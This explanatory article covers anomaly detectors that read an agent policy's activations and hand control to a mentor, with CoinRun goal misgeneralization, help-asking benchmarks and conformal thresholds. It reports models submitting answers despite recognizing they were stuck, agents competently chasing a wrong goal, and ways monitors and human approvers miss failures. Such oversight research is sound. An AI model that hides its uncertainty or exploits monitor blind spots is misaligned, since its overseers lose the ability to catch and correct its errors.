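# Anomaly detection on a policy's internal activations as an external trigger for asking for help

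## Why let a separate detector decide when an agent asks for help?

An external asking trigger decides when an AI agent should hand a decision to someone else, and it works separately from the agent's own choice of actions. The policy, the trained model that chooses those actions, normally works alone. When the trigger fires, a mentor (a person or a more competent system) decides or acts in the policy's place. One way to build such a trigger is to use anomaly detection, a machine learning technique that looks for inputs unlike a reference set of normal ones. A neural network turns each input into activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. A separate detector can read these activations and call the mentor when they look unlike those from training.

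Agents need mentors mainly because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations they meet in use and those they met in training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of mechanical wear, people who interfere, and materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle. Some failures under shift are easy to spot because the agent stalls or flails, but others look like competent work.

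### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The standard example of a competent-looking failure comes from CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places for the test, the agents still capably reached the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

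This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, after a distribution shift, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a loss of capability by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Let $p_{agt}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{dev}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over fixed policies that pursue nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward at test while $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a gridworld small enough to compute both averages, the "agent" explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and acted at random elsewhere.

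The averages can't feasibly be computed for a game like CoinRun, so the diagnosis there is based on the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This fits a goal of "move right" better than "go to the wall". The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible.

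Success rates alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour at test. But someone has to know in advance that the coin might move. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirmed that more varied training fixes CoinRun, and they say the core problem with this remedy is that it is difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of variety.

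### The habit of asking comes from the same training

Shah and colleagues explain why correct training rewards do not determine which goal an agent learns. Training searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. If two functions both score well there but behave differently on other inputs, which one training finds depends on the training method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

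*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this as a lemma. Suppose two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. If training can return any robustly capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, then it can return one that pursues the second goal. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict which goal an agent will pursue, so far in a deliberately simple setting.

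If the designers add "ask the mentor" to the list of actions and train the agent to use it well, asking becomes one more behaviour learned from the same data, and the same argument applies. "Ask when the situation is unfamiliar" and "ask when one of these known difficulties comes up" can earn identical rewards throughout training. In CoinRun the problem would be worse. An agent that has mastered the training levels succeeds without help, so any penalty for asking would teach it never to ask. On a level with a moved coin, it would pursue the wrong goal without asking for help, because training never contained a case that would have corrected the goal or the failure to ask.

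A model that learns to ask for help can also ask too often. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it still asked questions like "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew every value. The ten examples were as consistent with "ask at least once, then answer" as with the intended rule. According to the forum discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers had guessed that a model might learn to value information gathering for its own sake, and their test of that guess worked immediately. The failure was easy to produce on purpose, but that is weak evidence about how often it arises by itself.

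*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on much more capable systems, takes the argument further. Corrigibility means, roughly, a disposition to accept correction, and it can include alerting developers to one's own flaws. The essay argues that developers can test and patch this disposition until it passes every test they can run, leaving only the flaws that appear after a later shift. Training on each observed failure removes the behaviour, but nobody can tell whether it also removes the cause. The essay calls this route "near guaranteed to fail", an estimate based on its author's attempts to imagine hidden flaws. The argument about untestable shifts seems sound to a point, but the essay doesn't give enough support for that level of confidence.

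Recent language models also give reason to doubt that an agent trained to decide when to ask must fail. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave models a tool for questioning a simulated human. The models passed 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its asking on coding tasks, and vice versa.

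Newer models have also improved a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 38 on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, while the leaders in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2, score about 80 and 77.

Moving from database tasks to coding is a fairly mild shift, though, because the gaps in both domains follow the same design criteria and the instructions tell the model that a human is available. The failures in the original experiments are more useful here. GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs, so they rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed under alignment, the model recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

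Pochampally (2026) found a related gap in *DelegationBench*, where all ten models tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models scored at least 97.3% when a written policy settled the right decision, so inability to follow rules does not explain the gap.

A separate detector could call the mentor when a model's activations contain signs of trouble that don't affect its behavior. If the model hasn't detected the problem at all, its activations may not contain any signs for the detector to find.

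### One time step with a detector attached

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, describe the arrangement as two policies that take turns controlling one body, with a separate coordination policy choosing between them at every time step. The CoinRun experiments of Trinh and colleagues include a concrete case. One time step runs like this:

1. The game supplies an observation $s_t$, the current screen image.
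2. The policy processes the image. Its penultimate layer produces a vector of activations, $\phi(s_t)$, from which it computes the probabilities of its possible actions.
3. The detector turns that vector into an anomaly score, $g(\phi(s_t))$, a number that rises as the features look less like the reference data. The reference data here come from the agent's own play on training levels.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$. Above it, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the policy's action goes ahead.
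5. The game advances, and the next screen image starts the cycle again.

In symbols, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_m$ for the mentor:

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_m(s_t) & \text{if } g(\phi(s_t)) > \lambda \\ \pi(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mentor, which stood in for a supervisor who knows the right move, was a second agent that the researchers had trained on levels with moved coins. They set thresholds at percentiles of the scores from training levels. For example, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags about one training step in twenty, though it may flag far more or far fewer after a shift. The mentor controls a single step unless the next score also exceeds the threshold. The policy does not decide when the mentor takes over, and nothing in its training rewarded it for avoiding the mentor.

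### What "external" can mean

A detector can be external to the policy in four senses. It can have its own parameters, which training the policy does not adjust. It can have its own training objective, such as fitting normal data closely instead of winning points. It can use features from a separately trained encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into features). And it can have its own input, such as a second camera feed that the policy doesn't receive.

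| Source of the request for help | Own parameters | Own objective | Own features | Own input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask" as one of the policy's actions | No | No | No | No |
| Detector on the policy's activations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Detector with its own encoder, same screen image | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detector with its own encoder and a second camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot navigation system in *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) belongs in the second row. A secondary policy decides when to call a human, and its training rewards success and penalizes unnecessary human action. This policy has its own parameters and objective, but its information about the scene comes from the navigation policy's encoder.

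Giving the detector its own parameters and objective deals with the worry that the habit of asking will misgeneralize along with the goal, but it doesn't recover information that the policy's features leave out. If two observations $s$ and $s'$ produce the same activations, $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$, then any detector $g$ gives them the same output, $g(\phi(s)) = g(\phi(s'))$. So if moving the coin doesn't change the activations, no detector that reads only those activations can flag the move. Trinh and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their CoinRun agent.

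The policy's activations may still be worth reading. Raw images vary in many ways unrelated to the task, and Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin fills very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A policy's features may filter out much of this variation. Activations may also reveal unusual reasoning behind an output when the input looks ordinary, which is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection.

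The central question is whether a detector that reads the policy's representations can succeed where the policy fails, and whether a separately trained encoder does better. An early version of this question appears in the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*. One participant proposed shutting an agent down whenever its input compresses badly under a model fitted to the training data. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit would see daylight and open sky, which would compress badly, so the robot would stop. Another participant replied that a new machine on the factory floor might compress well and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal, because the compressed version could land on a familiar point that means something different from what the designers expect.

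### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Answering that question takes some way to score detectors. The detection rate is the share of anomalous cases that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake. Take five normal time steps with anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four anomalous ones with scores of 0.25, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Both rates depend on the threshold:

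| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one anomalous and one normal step. The anomalous step scores higher in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8.

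That number does not depend on how rare anomalies are, but the mentor's workload does. Suppose the detector runs for 1,000 steps at the 0.50 threshold, and 20 of the steps are anomalous. It flags 15 of those and 196 of the 980 normal steps, so the mentor gets 211 calls, about 7% of them for real anomalies.

The scores also depend on what counts as anomalous. A flag on benign novelty, an unfamiliar situation that the policy handles correctly, counts as a correct detection if the label means "unfamiliar input" but as a false alarm if it means "the policy errs". The most important cases for safety are silent failures, where the policy errs and the detector raises no flag. A detector can have a high AUROC for unfamiliar inputs and still leave many of these failures unflagged.

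## How do detectors measure unfamiliarity in a network's features?

In the CoinRun loop, the anomaly score $g(\phi(s_t))$ can be almost any function that turns a vector of activations into one number. Most functions in use come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for image classifiers, which looks for images from a different distribution than the training data. They also work for agents, with small changes, because a policy network also turns an image into features and then into scores for a few options.

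### Collecting the features

Fitting a detector takes four steps, and none of them changes the policy:

1. The designer picks a trusted set, meaning reference examples of normal, acceptable behaviour. For a game agent these could be screens from successful play on training levels.
2. The policy processes each example with its weights frozen, and the designer records the activations at one layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Averaging each grid gives one number per channel, so 2,048 channels become a vector of 2,048 numbers.
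3. The designer estimates whatever the score needs from these vectors, such as a mean and covariance, a stored list, or the weights of a small extra network.
4. The detector scores some normal examples that played no part in the fitting, which gives the ordinary range of scores.

Detectors usually use the penultimate layer, just before the output, though this is more a convention than a finding. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computed the same score at different depths of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For several kinds of unfamiliar image, the earlier layers worked better than the last one.

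Adding up the scores from all layers, with a weight for each, raised the detection rate for photographs of house numbers from 54.5% to 91.5% at a 5% false alarm rate. The weights came from a logistic regression on validation samples, so the designer needs samples that stand in for the anomalies. Early layers also keep more detail about texture and colour, which probably makes them more sensitive to harmless changes.

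### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues' score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector $h = \phi(s)$ lies from the average, relative to how much the features normally vary. For a classifier with classes $c$, the score is

$$g(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how pairs of features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where normal data vary a lot and magnifies them in directions where normal data hardly vary.

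Take two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The squared distance of a point $(x, y)$ is $x^2/4 + y^2/0.25$:

| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 |

The point (3, 0) is further from the mean than (0, 2) in ordinary distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations away. The detector therefore rates (0, 2) as much more unusual.

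The method assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's features and found that they did not have this shape. A policy's training screens also have no class labels. A designer can fit one Gaussian to all the features, but if the normal features form two clusters, around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), the mean falls in the empty gap between them, and a point there would get the lowest possible anomaly score. Treating each action as a class may help if the features for each action form one cluster.

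Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. With 2,000 features, the matrix has about two million distinct entries. A small sample will, by chance, underestimate the variance in some directions, and inverting the matrix magnifies those errors.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, tested Mahalanobis distance by drawing training and test points from the same 2,000-dimensional Gaussian. Under the true distribution, a typical point lies about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the mean. When they fitted a model to 5,000 points, new normal points lay so far out that an outlier had to be more than 62 away to stand out. Fitting the model to 20,000 points lowered that threshold to 50.

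In another of their simulations, with two clusters and 1,000 training points in each, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. This is an extreme case because there were no more points than dimensions. But a score that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 0.8 on the same data.

An agent's reference data may be less varied than the number of frames suggests. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so 5,000 of them contain far less variety than 5,000 separate photographs. A threshold set on the same frames used to fit the model will also be too low, because new normal frames score higher than those frames do.

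One way to reduce the estimation error is to ignore correlations and keep only each feature's variance, as in the worked example. Maciejewski and colleagues found that neither this approach nor a shared covariance was best on every benchmark. Scaling features to equal length before fitting the Gaussian seems to help across network designs, according to Mueller and Hein (2025), as cited in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

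### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by keeping all the reference vectors. They scale every vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new one to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set:

$$g(h) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

A familiar input has many close neighbours, so even the 50th nearest is close. Using the 50th instead of the closest also keeps one strange example in the trusted set from making all the inputs near it look normal. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for a similar dataset with 100 classes.

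Scaling feature vectors to the same length matters a lot, and nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's raw features. But scaling also removes any information in a vector's length, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) become the same point.

The detector's main drawback is how much it has to store. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, it keeps about 25.6 million numbers, while a covariance matrix for the same features has about 262,000. Approximate search keeps the lookup to milliseconds, even with billions of stored images.

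On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, at a 5% false alarm rate, nearest neighbours detected an average of 70.9% of unfamiliar images across five test sets, compared with 62.1% for Mahalanobis distance. The results varied widely by test set. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than nearest neighbours on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955) but a much lower one on photographs of places (0.696 against 0.899).

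Both distances also include features that have nothing to do with the anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how much this matters by using the anomalous images themselves to pick the most useful directions in feature space. Measuring Mahalanobis distance in only those directions raised AUROC by more than 0.1 on average. However, the best directions for one kind of anomaly made detection of other kinds worse, so a designer who doesn't know which kind to expect can't choose them in advance.

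### Deep SVDD

Another option is to train a network whose output makes anomalies easy to measure. In Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, this became Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD. It trains a network $\omega$ with weights $W$ to place all normal examples close to a fixed centre $c$. The network can take the raw image as input or, for a detector on a policy, the policy's activations $h$:

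$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \omega(h_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert_F^2, \qquad g(h) = \lVert \omega(h; W) - c \rVert^2$$

The term with $\gamma$ penalizes large weights. To map varied normal examples to one point, the network has to extract the properties they share. An input without those properties should be mapped further from that point. After training, the detector needs only the weights and the centre.

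A network that maps every input to the centre $c$ has a perfect training score but detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove two ways it can happen. If training can move the centre, setting all weights to zero is an optimal solution. If a hidden layer has bias terms, which are constants added to its output, the network can learn to output $c$ for every input. They therefore remove the biases and fix the centre at the average output of the untrained network. A milder version of the problem may remain, because the training objective still favours discarding features that vary among normal examples, and an anomaly may differ from them only in those features.

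### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted to reward game-playing agents for reaching new places. Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network $f^*$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the reference data, and the score is its error:

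$$g(h) = \lVert f_\theta(h) - f^*(h) \rVert^2$$

The predictor learns to match the target's outputs, which have no meaning in themselves, so that its predictions will be accurate on inputs like its training data and, ideally, inaccurate on others.

Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten zeros and varying numbers of images of a second digit. The error on new images of the second digit fell as its share of the training data rose. A predictor that matched the target on every input would detect nothing, but ordinary training didn't produce one in this experiment.

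Using a fixed network as the target also avoids a problem with predicting the next screen. A television showing static would look new forever, because no model can predict the static, but a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. The network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues describe normalizing them as crucial. Without normalization, the target's outputs may barely vary and carry little information.

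A standard way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions vary. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that random network distillation gives an equivalent estimate with two networks, in the idealized case where all the networks are infinitely wide and share an architecture. Half its mean squared error over $K$ outputs then has the same distribution as the variance among the predictions of $K+1$ separately trained networks.

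The theorem explains why the error should rise on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee a particular value, because real networks are finite and networks in the infinite limit do not learn new features. The raw error also has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalized distance, unlike a count of previous visits.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a policy by using the policy's frozen observation encoder in both networks. Only the predictor's remaining layers need training, so a small set of successful runs is enough. They also argue that anomalies in these features indicate failure better than anomalies in raw images, but whether this holds depends on how the robots then perform.

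### Density under a learned flow

The Mahalanobis example can also be understood as rescaling the features. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation moves (3, 0) to (1.5, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 4), which have squared lengths of 2.25 and 16. The rescaling makes a stretched cloud of points round, so ordinary distance then works.

A normalizing flow does the same for clouds of more complicated shape. It is an invertible neural network $f$ that maps the reference features to a standard Gaussian, and it gives each feature vector a probability density:

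$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(f(h)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|, \qquad g(h) = -\log p(h)$$

Here $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around $h$, and without it the densities would not integrate to one. The assumption is that the flow will give low density to anything unlike the reference data.

This assumption fails badly on raw images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Flows mostly learned that neighbouring pixels have similar colours, which is true of nearly any image. Detection improved when the researchers trained flows on high-level features from another network, which is one reason to fit a flow to activations.

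Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, fit flows to the observation features of robot policies. In their type of flow, computing the determinant term of the density requires an integral that is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They propose leaving this term out and scoring the input by $\lVert f(h) \rVert^2$, its squared distance from the centre of the Gaussian. This score is easier to compute, but it no longer ranks inputs by their density unless the flow stretches space equally everywhere.

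Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, study flows that do have this property. With a Gaussian centred at $c$ and a suitable variance, training such a flow means minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(h) - c \rVert^2 - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

This is Deep SVDD with a different penalty, which prevents collapse because shrinking everything to a point would send the determinant to zero and the loss to infinity. In industrial inspection benchmarks, replacing standard flows with these flows consistently improved detection and made training more stable.

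### Scores from the output

A detector can also skip the features and use the network's output. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a policy with a fixed list of actions produces one per action. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{\ell_k} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. Three common scores follow:

- **Maximum probability**, $-\max_k p_k$, is high when no option stands out.
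- **Entropy**, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when the probability is spread over many options.
- **Energy**, $-T\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}$, is high when all the logits are low. The temperature $T$ is usually 1.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced the energy score for classifiers. The score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a maximum probability of 0.88 and an entropy of 0.37, but their energies are −2.13 and −12.13, so (2, 0) is much more suspicious by this score. Softmax training doesn't directly set the overall level, though, so whether it correlates with familiarity has to be checked for each network.

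These scores need reference vectors only to set a threshold. Some robot policies generate continuous movements and have no list of probabilities, so Römer and colleagues sample a batch of planned movements, sort them into bins and compute the entropy of the distribution across bins. They don't use variance because it is high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, even if nothing is wrong.

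All output scores assume that the network is less certain about unfamiliar inputs. *CORE* (2026) points out that the logits depend only on the part of the features that the output layer uses, so these scores miss an unfamiliar input that produces confident logits. This is a serious weakness when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because if it runs confidently to the right-hand wall, its entropy will be low and it won't call the mentor.

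Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, trained CoinRun agents on only four levels each and tested whether the entropy of an agent's policy distinguished those levels from new ones. Eight of the 40 agents reached the maximum reward. For these eight, the final policy's entropy had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76, which the researchers considered unreliable.

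Snapshots taken after the first training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78. The idea was that training lowers entropy on familiar screens, but these networks had barely been trained. Something else must explain much of the separation, perhaps visual differences that even a nearly random network reflects.

### How the methods compare now

The methods differ most clearly in what they store and compute. Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of reference examples:

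| Score | Main assumption | Stored after fitting | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One Gaussian cloud per class | Class means and a $d \times d$ matrix | About $d^2$ multiplications per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Normal inputs have close neighbours | All $n$ vectors | Up to $n$ comparisons, fewer if approximate |
| Deep SVDD | Normal inputs share learnable properties | One network | One pass |
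| Random network distillation | The predictor fails where it had no data | Two networks | Two passes |
| Flow density | A learned map makes normal features Gaussian | One invertible network | One pass and a determinant |
| Output scores | The network is less certain on unfamiliar inputs | Only a threshold | Almost nothing |

How detectors rank by accuracy depends on the dataset and network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods for already trained networks on OpenOOD, a standard set of image benchmarks. Only the method it proposed ranked in the top three for every dataset and network. That method belongs to a family that reshapes the activations before scoring them, for example by clipping very large values.

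*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) compares four of the scores above on classifiers that each learned a single kind of image. The AUROC values were:

| Training images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Energy | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Fashion | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.924 |
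| Food | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.874 | 0.794 |
| Garbage | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance outperforms nearest neighbours in every row, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse on average on CIFAR-10. Energy has a small lead on food, well within the reported variation. Maximum probability comes last each time, although Li and colleagues find it highly competitive on other recent benchmarks.

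In *CORE*'s benchmarks, output scores were the most consistent across architectures, while feature scores differed most between convolutional networks and transformers. A feature score that worked on one policy may therefore need retesting when the designers change the policy's architecture.

A full covariance matrix is risky for an agent with few reference runs and thousands of features. Nearest neighbours or a variance-only distance are easier to fit, and random network distillation is worth trying if the inputs are well normalized. But these benchmarks mostly test classifiers on unfamiliar images, and no score can use information that is missing from the features.

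## How does a score become a request for help, and what can be guaranteed?

An anomaly score can trigger a request for help only after someone sets a threshold. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 16, for example, is high only if normal inputs usually score lower. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores of normal inputs, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun.

### A threshold with a guarantee

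With a small sample, a percentile is only a rough estimate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision rule with a known error rate, corrects for the sample size. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a version for outliers. The designer picks the highest acceptable false alarm rate, $\alpha$, and sorts the scores of $n$ normal examples that played no part in the fitting, from lowest to highest: $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$. The threshold is

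$$\lambda = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The score of a new normal input then exceeds $\lambda$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, with 99 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the old ones, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five.

The argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, which means that they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The data need not be Gaussian or have any other particular shape.

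Small samples limit how low the false alarm rate can be set. If $k = n+1$, the threshold is infinite and the detector never flags anything, so a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 normal examples. Römer and colleagues had ten successful robot runs for each of their real-world tasks, so the lowest rate this rule can support for each task is 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how much the rate for a single set can differ from the target. With 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 1%, the actual rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

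This derivation doesn't involve anomalous inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many of them the detector will catch. A detector that gave every screen a random score would satisfy the guarantee, but at a 1% false alarm rate it would catch only 1% of the dangerous screens.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic example in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*. They trained a model on collision-free driving to predict the result of each steering choice near an obstacle. The predictions barely changed with the steering, so the predicted results of untried steering looked like the training data. Across all the steering changes they tested, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below a threshold calibrated to accept 90% of normal data.

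### When the calibration data no longer match

An agent's experience fits the exchangeability assumption poorly because consecutive frames resemble each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as further problems for robots.

Because frames within a run resemble each other, the designer can calibrate on whole runs instead, taking the highest score from each normal run and applying the conformal rule to those maxima. At most a share $\alpha$ of new normal runs will then contain any false alarm, which is much stricter than the same rate per step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of normal 200-step runs would contain at least one.

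Calibrating on whole runs doesn't help when the environment changes. If new lighting raises every score, the false alarm rate can rise to almost any level. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that gives more weight to calibration examples that are more common under the new conditions. It requires knowing how much more or less likely each input has become, so it suits a known change, such as a hospital with fewer infant patients than the calibration data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests failure detectors on robot policies, and its guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. Experiments have to show how well the detectors work on failed runs or under unfamiliar conditions.

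Designers who monitor conformal p-values to detect a shift in the data can miss it. An input's p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own, and under exchangeability these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that they can stay evenly spread after a drastic change in the data, even if the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution. A flag rate that stays at 1% is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

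### Rare anomalies and the mentor's time

Even a detector that performs as intended can produce mostly useless requests. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 5 are truly unfamiliar, and the detector has a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate:

- It flags about 100 of the 9,995 normal steps.
- It flags 4 of the 5 unfamiliar ones.

The mentor gets 104 requests, and fewer than 4% of them are useful. For half the requests to be useful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04% without any loss of detection. The same arithmetic applies to software agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

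If every useful request prevents an error, the 104 requests are worthwhile when an error is more than 26 times as bad as an interruption. That threshold is easy to meet when the error is a crash but hard to meet when it is a lost game.

This calculation assumes that the mentor responds as well to the hundredth request as to the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, the 4 useful requests in the example would prevent about 0.5 errors.

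The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and the company used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. People may also pay more attention when they have to choose an action than when they can click "approve". In ordinary use of the same product, users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown but only 3% of individual requests. Still, the decline within sessions is a serious concern for any detector that often triggers requests for help.

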